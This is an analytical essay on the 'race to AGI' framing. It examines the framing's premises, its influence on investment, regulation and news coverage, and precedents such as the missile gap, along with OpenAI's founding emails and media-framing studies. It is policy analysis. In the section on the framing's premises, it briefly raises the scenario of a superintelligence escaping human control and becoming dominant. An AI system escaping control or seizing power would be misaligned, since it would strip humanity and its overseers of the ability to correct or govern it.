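# The "race to AGI" framing: its effects on investment, regulation and news coverage, and why it resists calls to slow down

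## What the race framing claims and how a framing can have effects

The "race to AGI" framing describes AI development as a contest that one company or country will win. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Many of the politicians, technology executives and journalists who use the framing conclude from it that whoever slows down will lose. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a story has taken hold in the United States that the country is already in such a race with China.

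The phrase "race to AGI" covers three things that need separate evidence. The first is the competition itself, in which companies bid for the same researchers and governments publish plans to lead. The second is talk about the competition in speeches, testimony, headlines and letters to investors. The third is the effect of that talk on what people do. Whether the competition is fierce or exaggerated, the word "race" could be very powerful or could never have changed a vote.

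### AGI, frames and the two races

Definitions of AGI differ, so the finish line depends on which one a speaker uses. Rendall and colleagues set the threshold at the level of the most competent humans across most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which they cite, used a different threshold, AI that outperforms humans on nearly all tasks, and respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Forecasts have shortened considerably since then, and a few researchers hold that AGI has already arrived, which would mean that developers have continued racing past the finish line.

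A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who is responsible and what to do about it. For example, a company that holds back a new model for two months of extra tests seems careful in a story about product safety, but seems to lose ground in a story about a race. The race framing presents AI development as a contest with rivals, a finish line and a large penalty for coming second. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words of talk about AI by politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. He found four dominant frames, which he calls Journey-Race, Journey, War and Building. Each has its own account of who is responsible and what the prize is, and the Building frame has no second place.

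People also use "race" for two different contests. In the company race, AI developers compete with one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists market share, the best talent and data, and the chance to set industry standards as the potential gains for early developers. In the state race, countries compete, chiefly the United States and China, and people describe the prizes as military and political as well as commercial. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses the corporate race and the military race separately.

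The difference matters for any slowdown. A slowdown here means a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, from a delayed release to an agreed halt. A government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory, so that no domestic rival gains by ignoring it, but no authority can impose a rule on both the United States and China. If one American developer holds back and another overtakes it, the first loses customers but the country loses very little. Executives still often argue from the race between states. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta competes with other American developers, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

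### The five premises

Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's version of the claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Spelled out, the claim has five premises.

1. There is a finish line, usually AGI or superintelligence, and reaching it settles the contest.
2. Rivals are running towards it.
3. The winner gains a lasting advantage. In the strongest version this is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly.
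4. Second place is very costly.
5. Speed decides the result.

The claim that "slowing down means losing" depends on all five. Without the first and third, the race is ordinary competition, in which a company or country that delays loses money and position but can catch up later. Speakers easily shift between the strong claim and the weak one because the word "race" fits both.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, treated the first premise as an open question in a talk whose slides the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. He described the AI of that time as many different competitions with changing leaders. He thought AGI was still speculative, but that the dynamic could change if AGI came to seem imminent. He asked whether there would then be room for many winners and whether anyone could reach an unassailable lead, and under these questions he wrote "Beliefs matter."

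Companies copy most technologies within a few years, but those who expect a lead in AI to last usually point to a feedback loop. AI systems help with AI research, which produces better systems that do the next round of research faster. Similar loops may run through chip design and investment. In such an "intelligence explosion", an initial lead of a few months could become enormous. Some writers have concluded that the first state or group to reach superintelligence could take over the world. The AI Now Institute describes the "arms race" rhetoric in similar terms, as a zero-sum game in which the winner gains economic, political and military dominance as well as the best technology.

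Rendall and colleagues report several doubts about this. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a rival could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived, which would weaken the fifth premise as well as the third, because a country that rushes ahead and then loses its secrets helps its rival advance.

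Another premise, rarely stated, is that the winner controls what it has built. Rendall and colleagues warn that if a superintelligence escapes human control, the system itself may end up dominant, and no country will have won. On the second premise, they write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, address the step from the premises to the policy. They dispute the common view that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does.

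### Risks of the talk and risks of the race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) is probably the first paper to examine the race rhetoric as a subject in its own right. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote it in late 2017, when AGI was a fringe topic in most parliaments. They said the rhetoric reflected real shifts, since industry research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented people and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. But they assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The risks they put first are corner-cutting on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict.

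Either harm can come from a real race or from mere talk of one, but in different ways. In a real race, a company that spends two more months on tests may lose customers to one that does not, so each trims its tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes this as a collective action problem, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like and their relative positions stay about the same. If there is only talk of a race, a legislator who believes that a foreign rival is about to win may drop a safety rule even though no rival is close. Officials abroad may also read an ordinary research programme as a bid for dominance and respond with a programme of their own. *Against the new space race* lists pressure on governments to regulate less as one harm of the rhetoric itself, along with the habit of seeing technology as a zero-sum game.

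The remedies differ too, because parties who really are racing need an agreement that each can check, while those who only think they are racing might make considerable progress with better information and different language. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for ways to describe the rush to powerful AI that would foster collaboration.

### Three ways talk can change conduct

**Expectations.** A technology that does not yet work has no sales to show, so its backers raise money on a promise. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations of the future supply much of the momentum behind ventures in science and technology, above all before a product reaches the market, when its value is unproven but it still needs investment. Once money has been raised, the promise becomes an obligation. Suppose a developer tells investors it will reach AGI before its rivals.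 Investors pay for data centres, lenders expect repayment on a schedule, and managers hire against the plan. Delay would now break a commitment, which gives the company a new reason to keep describing the contest as urgent, even if everyone involved is honest and the forecast is correct.

**Securitisation** is the political scientist Ole Wæver's term for turning an issue into a matter of security. His 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that is itself an action, as naming a ship is. A state representative who calls something a security problem claims a special right "to use whatever means are necessary to block it". A security problem, in Wæver's sense, threatens the existence of the state as a sovereign unit. It takes priority over every other question because they all depend on the state's survival, so even sound complaints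 about cost, privacy or due process have to wait. Wæver adds that those in power can easily use securitisation for their own ends.

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in a 1998 book. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they distinguished a securitising move, or attempt, from securitisation, which happens only if the relevant audience accepts that the threat is existential and the emergency measures are necessary. The audience can be the public or a small group of officials.

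The race between states lends itself to such a move. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* breaks the argument that technology executives have put to American politicians into two steps: the United States and China are locked in an AI race, and China is an existential threat to American democracy, so America must win at all costs. The first step alone would justify some hurry, but the second is a reason to dismiss objections in advance. Critics of speed make a similar move when they warn that superintelligence could end human control of the future and ask for extraordinary measures to prevent it. The theory provides no basis for choosing between the two threats. Some critics of the theory complain that it takes national security threats too lightly, and others say that certain dangers, such as climate change, are grave enough to justify extraordinary measures.

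The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) starts from a sentence by W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton illustrates the idea with an invented bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. He applies the term only to a prophecy that is false at first but prompts new behaviour that makes it come true. The prophet then cites the outcome as proof that he was right from the start.

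He gives a second example, closer to AI. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. The worry is that belief in an AI race works the same way. American officials say that China is racing and speed up, Chinese officials see this and speed up too, and the Americans then point to China. A 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy makes this argument directly. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises the contributors' view that the race framing's power lies less in its accuracy than in its capacity to fulfil itself.

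The charge that race talk is a self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to prove because Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start. If both countries were already racing before anyone said so, the talk may have made things worse, but it was not a self-fulfilling prophecy. An arms build-up can also start without a false belief through the security dilemma, in which one state arms to be safe, its neighbours cannot tell whether it means to attack, and they arm in turn.

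Belief can make only part of the claim true. Merton remarks that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Of the five premises, the second is like the bank, because people who believe in a race may start to compete. The third is much more like the comet. Whether a lead in superintelligence would last depends mainly on how AI systems improve and how well rivals can copy or counter them, and believing in a lasting lead in Washington or Beijing will not make it possible. Two countries could therefore start a real race because they believe in a lasting lead that neither can achieve.

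Merton thought a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people abandon the belief about their situation that started it, and he did not expect information campaigns to achieve that. He also mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior so that the predicted event never happens. A warning about an AI race could work that way if it frightened two governments into an agreement.

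### Grades of evidence

All three mechanisms are plausible, and plausibility is cheap. The evidence that a framing had an effect comes in four grades.

| Grade | What a researcher shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Somebody used the framing in a speech, a filing or an article | Whether anyone acted on it |
| Sequence | The framing came first and a decision followed | Whether the deciders would have done the same anyway and chose the words to defend it |
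| Association | People exposed to the framing differ from people who were not | Whether the framing changed them, or they sought it out because they already agreed |
| Experiment | Researchers exposed people at random, and the exposed ones behaved differently | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it holds outside the experiment |

Stone's count of frames is evidence that the race framing is used, as are the newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings in which Transformer found technology companies promoting the race with China. But even widespread use does not show that the framing has an effect.

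Experiments, the top grade of evidence, have their own weakness. An experimenter can randomly assign a paragraph to a thousand voters and record their answers to a questionnaire, but this doesn't measure what they do. Experimenters also can't randomly assign beliefs to a government such as China's. For the largest decisions, the best available evidence will usually be the order of events, which varies in quality. Internal papers in which officials weigh a rule, cite the rival and then drop the rule are much better evidence that the framing had an effect than a speech in March followed by a law in June, which shows little.

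Neither the four grades nor the motives of people who use the framing determine whether it is true. Talk of a race could sway every legislature in the world and still be correct. Transformer notes that the investor Marc Andreessen named Chinese global dominance as the greatest risk of AI in an essay against AI safety regulation. An investor in technology companies stands to gain if legislators agree with him, which is a good reason to check his claim against other evidence but not a reason to think it false. Similarly, a company that has fallen behind would profit from a pause and may still be right to ask for one.

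## 1957 to 2022: from the missile gap to a declared AI race with China

Americans feared Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and Japanese computers in the early 1980s, and historians can now compare both fears with the rivals' actual capabilities. Each scare came with a large programme of public spending, and people who want more spending on AI still invoke "Sputnik", the satellite that set off the first scare.

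### Soviet missiles, predicted and found

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American politicians and officials came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and newspapers called the supposed shortfall the missile gap.

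Howard Stoertz, a CIA analyst, traced the American estimates in a 1968 paper that forms the core of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The later figures in the table come from two declassified State Department documents, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) and *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963).

| Date of the estimate | What American intelligence believed |
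|---|---|
| December 1957 | The Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | The Soviets would probably have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | The Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers |
| October 1963 | The Soviets had put their first ICBM on only four launchers at one site, besides those at the test range |

The first figure was about twenty times the top of the September 1961 range. The analysts could observe Soviet test flights but knew almost nothing about production or deployment. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, admitted in a February 1961 draft briefing that the evidence was too fragmentary to justify any number. He gave numbers anyway because he considered the Soviet ICBM "the single unanswerable threat to US security". If the weapon had mattered less, he wrote, the analysts could have waited for better evidence.

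They also decided that finding no missiles did not mean there were none. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had test-fired only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier of Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, knew from his company's experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. He suspected that the CIA was undercounting the tests, rather than that the Soviet programme was small, and he told Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of President Eisenhower's defence policy. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection from the CIA and the Kennedy Library.

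Each service's estimate also suited its budget interests. For mid-1961 the Air Force predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs, the Army and Navy about 50, and the CIA a number in between. A large Soviet force was the Air Force's main argument for several thousand ICBMs of its own, while the Army and Navy wanted the same money for other things. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the territory in question, the Air Force's intelligence chief still maintained that there were about 50 launchers. The Army and Navy had as much to gain from a low number as the Air Force had from a high one, but their prediction for mid-1961, though also too high, was closer to the truth.

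The missile gap became an issue in the 1960 election. "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival," John F. Kennedy told the Senate that year, in a speech that Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* recalled in 1961, when his new administration could not decide whether the gap existed. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* implies that U-2 spy plane photographs had already disproved the gap and that Richard Nixon, Kennedy's opponent, kept quiet to protect the secret. This probably overstates the evidence. Bird and Bird write that the U-2 never settled how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof that Kennedy was wrong to a satellite mission in late 1961.

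The scare increased weapons spending at first. Bird and Bird credit the Soviet successes of 1957 with new or faster funding for about a dozen American strategic weapons programmes at once. The discovery that there was no gap had much less effect. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, Robert McNamara proposed increasing the country's ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967, although he counted only 25 to 50 Soviet launchers and described the Soviet build-up as "deliberately paced, not a crash program". His stated reasons were a long list of Soviet military targets and a determination never to be seriously outnumbered. He also rejected the armed services' request for 3,569 missiles.

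Fear of the Soviets helped to start the programmes, but there were other arguments for continuing them once that fear turned out to be mistaken. The Soviets were still a real rival, with more than a hundred operational launchers by October 1963 and more being built. McNamara had written that future Soviet numbers would depend partly on American decisions, so some of that growth may have been a response to the American build-up, though the sequence of events does not show how much.

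The comparison with AGI fails in two ways. First, satellites could count missiles, so the dispute ended within four years. Nobody can count a rival's progress towards AGI in the same way, especially when experts disagree about what AGI is, so a false "AGI gap" could last much longer. Second, a lead in missiles did not settle the Cold War, because each side could still destroy the other. If a lead in superintelligence really would be permanent, underestimating a rival would be far more dangerous than it was in 1960, and a government would have better reason to plan for the worst case.

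The missile gap is also a convenient precedent for people who doubt the AI race. Kaplan notes that other agencies distrusted the Navy's low numbers partly because its intelligence chief had wrongly refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, a ten-year effort to build machines that could reason with stored knowledge, which researchers then saw as the route to artificial intelligence. *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West*, an unsigned online history, puts Japan's commitment at over ¥57 billion. That was a few hundred million dollars at the exchange rates of the time, less than the billion in the title. The history lists Alvey in Britain, ESPRIT in Europe and Strategic Computing in the United States as the Western programmes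 that followed.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran Strategic Computing from 1983 to 1993. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the programme, describes it as a billion-dollar effort to advance "machine intelligence" on many fronts at once, from chips to software. To appeal to the armed services, DARPA promised robot vehicles for the Army, software to help the Navy manage battles, and a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots. On these figures, the United States spent at least twice as much on Strategic Computing as Japan spent on the project that prompted it.

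It is less clear that Japan caused the spending. The defence website War on the Rocks traces Strategic Computing to DARPA's own view that the armed forces would soon need computers thousands of times faster than any that existed. Both accounts can be right, but Japan's project probably did more to justify Strategic Computing than to inspire it, since an agency that already wants a programme can get the money more easily when a foreign rival has just announced one.

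Neither programme produced what its sponsors had promised. The Japanese project built experimental computers that ran many logical inferences in parallel, but it had missed its larger goals by 1992 and failed commercially. War on the Rocks writes of Strategic Computing's "eventual collapse". The independent writer Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, instead calls the results mixed, perhaps because many of the goals were out of reach at the time at any level of spending. According to the publisher's summary of the standard history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the goal of machine intelligence gave the separate research projects a common purpose but did not solve the problem of coordinating them.

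This mistake differed from the one about missiles because Japan really was running the programme that Americans feared, and had announced it openly. Observers misjudged the technology. The two governments competed for a prize that neither could reach with the methods of the day, and the side that fell short first did not suffer for it. Saying that a rival is racing to AGI therefore involves two claims, that the rival is trying and that the attempt can succeed, and each needs its own evidence.

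This precedent has weakened because AI systems now work well enough to sell. In 1985 a sceptic could reasonably doubt that any existing method would lead to machine intelligence, but the progress since then has made that doubt harder to defend. Private companies also fund most of the present effort, whereas governments funded the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing and could end them when their terms ran out.

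### The company race: someone other than Google

The race to AGI among companies began with fear of another American company, Google. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory founded to build AGI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk about it. The email became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI.

Altman wrote in an email that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some kind of non-profit. In another email a month later, he wrote that the mission would be to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a leading requirement.

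Altman's argument depends on his opening assumption that nobody can stop AI, which rules out a slowdown and leaves only the choice of who builds it. He did not claim that Google was close to AGI, and in these lines he did not consider that a new competitor might make Google hurry. A person can hold this view sincerely, out of concern for safety, and still add a competitor to the race.

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, with backers pledging $1 billion. Emails from the lawsuit show that its leaders took the idea of a decisive advantage seriously. In September 2017, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They objected that Musk's plan for controlling OpenAI would give him the same opportunity.

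OpenAI warned in its April 2018 Charter that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

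In this promise, OpenAI accepted that AI companies were racing towards a finish line, but said that the company behind should drop out, which is the opposite of the usual conclusion. The promise bound OpenAI very little in practice, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close that rival was to AGI. The clause also applied only when a rival was ahead, so OpenAI had no duty to slow down if it was in the lead. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, which gave it a reason to keep up with its rivals.

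In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, told OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to stay relevant beside Google. The work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", he wrote in an email that OpenAI later published. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. After it released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, a group of its researchers left to found Anthropic because, according to Transformer, the company's pace alarmed them. Anthropic became a third competitor, founded out of worry about OpenAI much as OpenAI had been founded out of worry about Google. By the end of 2022 OpenAI had not invoked its promise to stop competing.

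### The state race: someone other than China

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to China from that plan. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, soon described the contest in a sponsored article as at least as consequential as the space race. The plan is evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but much weaker evidence that it had a secret programme to build AGI. Somebody in California was already telling the American government that such a programme existed.

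Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One unnamed official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", though this second-hand judgement does not tell us what Altman believed. In an email to Musk two years earlier, Altman had used "Manhattan Project" for his own project, with Google as the competitor. Like Lanphier in 1958, Altman was warning about a foreign programme when his own organisation stood to gain from the response.

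In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. A press photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared answer to proposals to break up Facebook: American technology companies were a key asset for the country, and a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones.

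The notes are better evidence than most speeches because they show that Facebook had prepared the argument as a defence against regulation. They don't show that it changed any senator's mind. The argument also did not involve AGI. Zuckerberg was defending an existing business against rules on data and competition, and he needed only the milder claim that delay would make American companies fall behind.

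By 2019 the argument had spread well beyond Facebook. Defence Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military on AI. Pete Buttigieg, then a candidate for the Democratic nomination, warned in a televised debate that China could soon "run circles around us" in AI. The Intercept complained that year that nobody calling for victory explained what winning would mean. It also objected to comparisons with Sputnik because they recalled the Moon landing but left out the nuclear arsenals that the same rivalry produced. The first criticism was fair, since Zuckerberg could call for lighter rules and Esper for engineers without agreeing on what it meant to win.

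The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence turned these warnings into a government programme. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Its other members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which sell computing services to the government. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," the commissioners wrote in their final report in March 2021. They asked Congress to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year, about five times its spending at the time. They also called for closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking machines.

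Several commissioners' employers would have gained from these proposals. But those commissioners were also among the few people who knew the technology well, and a commission without them would have been easier to trust but probably worse informed. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, a large increase but far short of five-fold. People who had worked for the commission or been close to it joined the Biden administration, which restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. The timing and the overlap in personnel suggest that the commission influenced these decisions, but do not prove it.

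By then the same argument was used for both the race between companies and the race between countries. In 2015 Altman had reasoned that somebody would build AGI, so it had better be somebody other than Google. The national version replaces Google with China, and the one careful laboratory with the United States. Any American developer, including Google, can use it, whatever its safety record. A company can then present its funding as spending on national defence, and a rule that slows it down as help for China, even when the competitor most likely to overtake it is also in California.

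Merging the race between companies with the race against China also undid OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stand aside for a "value-aligned" rival. A company can make that promise when the rival it fears is another company. But people who describe the rival as an authoritarian state whose victory must be prevented have already ruled out that anyone on the other side could be value-aligned.

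## How news coverage has presented AI as a contest, 2012 to 2026

Few people read commission reports or watch Senate hearings, so most people who heard of an AI race before 2022 probably learned of it from the news. Counts of how often American news presented AI as a contest vary widely. A strict search found this framing in about one AI article in seventy, while a loose search of a single newspaper found it in two out of three. Both counts end before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a daily news subject.

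### The strict count

*Mainframes*, a 2020 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined what its researchers called the competition frame. They counted any article that described AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies, including through phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". This frame is broader than the "race to AGI" framing because an article had to describe rivals, but not a finish line or a penalty for coming second.

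Researchers searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. The number of articles that presented AI as a contest grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. The researchers concluded that reporting on AI had become more varied.

They also sorted the articles by purpose. Most used the competition frame to explain the state of the world. A reporter who writes that two countries are competing is not necessarily asking either to hurry. A smaller but growing share used the frame to call for change or criticised the frame itself, and both were more common in Defense One, which prints opinion pieces, than in Reuters. In the United States, the people most often associated with the calls for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

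A second CSET brief, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), covered far more news. It searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020, picked out the 125,567 that mentioned AI, and looked for terms such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" within 20 characters of the mention. It also searched for three other frames: AI as a source of great wealth, as a destroyer of jobs, and as a maker of autonomous weapons.

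| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year the share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Imbrie and colleagues write that competition "predominates" among the four frames, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. But about 97% of the AI articles used none of the four, and many of those were plain financial reports or product advertisements.

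The search probably missed many contest stories, since 20 characters is only three or four words. An article with AI in the headline and the rivalry in the third paragraph would not have counted. When the researchers checked 250 articles, they found six that arguably belonged under one of the four frames. At that rate, the search missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. The combined share for the four frames would then be about 5%, though a sample of 250 allows only a rough estimate.

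Much of this coverage was also publicity. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, supplied 43% of the AI articles and 30% of those with the competition frame. The database didn't include the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Post. It did include the New York Times, where the search found the competition frame in 105 articles over nine years, roughly 3% of the newspaper's AI coverage. The Times used the Killer Robots frame slightly more often.

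### The loose count

The political scientist Daniel Schiff also studied the New York Times but got a different result. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), he found a competition frame in 3,957 of the 5,773 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence between 2017 and 2019, or 69%. He counted an article as using this frame if at least one word or phrase from his list appeared anywhere in it.

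Schiff's rule is so broad that nearly every frame looks common. He found an innovation frame in 90% of the same articles and an ethics frame in 68%, so the average article had more than two of his three frames. Much of this is probably due to the length of newspaper articles. When he applied the same approach to Twitter posts about AI, which are much shorter, he found the competition frame in only 13% of those by members of Congress and 4% of those by the public. The congressional share rose, though, from almost nothing in 2017 to about a quarter in 2019.

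Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, recommends a set of tests that Cappella and Jamieson proposed in 1997 for deciding whether something is a frame. One test is whether people can easily tell it apart from other frames. A list of keywords cannot distinguish a story about an AI race from a story about hospital software that mentions a competitor, though a human reader usually can. The strict count is therefore the better guide to how many articles were about an AI contest, though it is too low. The loose count shows that competitive language was common in long articles that mentioned AI, whatever their main subject.

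### Two newspapers and two countries

Nguyen and Hekman compared how the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, portrayed the competition between the United States and China to lead in AI. They analysed 3,055 texts, partly by hand and partly with a dictionary search and software that recognises names.

The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post described what AI could do in similar ways, but they differed over its risks. The Washington Post was more critical of the technology, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. A newspaper can therefore report on the contest with China and still have doubts about the technology. Nguyen and Hekman chose the rivalry as their subject, so their results do not measure how much of either newspaper's AI coverage was about it.

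### After ChatGPT

The best evidence on how ChatGPT changed the news comes from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). The study covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. Its abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but its monthly averages rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

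Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation its words describe, such as a warning or an act of leadership. Labels for leadership, mostly by executives, politicians and lawmakers, grew from 0.6% to 1.1% of all labels, and the share for warnings roughly tripled. They published no figures on the language of races or competition. The nearest label they reported was probably "hostile encounter", which rose from 0.12% to 0.16%, but the change was not statistically significant in their test.

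About 1.9% of articles mentioned AGI, both before and after the launch. So by May 2023, very few articles on these popular sites could have described a race to AGI by name. Readers were much more likely to see a story about Google and Microsoft competing over chatbots, a contest that doesn't depend on AGI or on either company winning permanently.

Some later studies addressed different questions. Graves-Sandriman examined British newspaper coverage of generative AI, which produces text or images, up to the end of 2023 and found frames such as "Human-Like", "Revolutionary" and "Important". *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) analysed 208 articles from a single year in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal to find out whether hype or disappointment characterised the coverage.

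The CSET and Schiff counts cannot show how much AI news in 2025 or 2026 was about a race. The number of such stories has almost certainly grown, since AI news of every kind has. Their share may still have fallen if articles about AI in schools and offices increased faster, which would repeat the pattern CSET found after 2015.

### Who gets to speak

Imbrie and colleagues found that articles with the competition frame mentioned Donald Trump more often than any other person and Google more often than any other organisation. AI companies made up 36% of the organisations named in these articles, universities 6% and non-governmental organisations 2%. These counts may include people who were mentioned but not quoted, and organisations that were mentioned by their critics.

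*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, by Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, compared software that recognises names with human coders who recorded who was speaking in news coverage of AI. It covered Swiss, German, British and American quality papers and tabloids from November 2020 to November 2022. The software overstated the role of politicians and understated that of journalists. By the human count, business people and scientists had the most prominent voices, and journalists supplied much of the context themselves.

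Zai and colleagues had no category for stories that presented AI as a contest. They filed worries about dependence on countries such as China under "economic consequences", so that frame may include some race stories. Economic consequences and progress were the two dominant frames in their sample, and most of the positions in both were favourable to AI.

Companies clearly have a voice in AI news, but it is less clear that they use it to talk about a race. The main evidence that they do is Stone's study of how different groups discuss AI, which he presented in an August 2024 talk. He reported that industry speakers used race metaphors "with striking discipline", while advocates and academics switched between many metaphors. But his material came from committee hearings, speeches and social media comments rather than news articles.

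The talk contains no frequencies, so it doesn't show how large the difference was. Stone later described his method in *Narrative Frames* (2026). He sorted 685 common metaphors into 49 types, checked them against 82 earlier studies, and defined the race type by its emphasis on speed, direct competition, rules and rewards. He acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether different people applying his types would get the same results. His comparison is a promising hypothesis until someone publishes the counts for each group of speakers.

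Stone infers from the consistency of industry speakers' language that they choose their words strategically. Some surely do, as Zuckerberg's prepared notes from 2018 suggest, but people who compete for customers every day might talk about a race without being advised to. The race metaphor is also compatible with calls for rules, as one of Stone's own examples shows. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators that companies were racing to be first, and in the same passage called for testing and auditing at "regular checkpoints".

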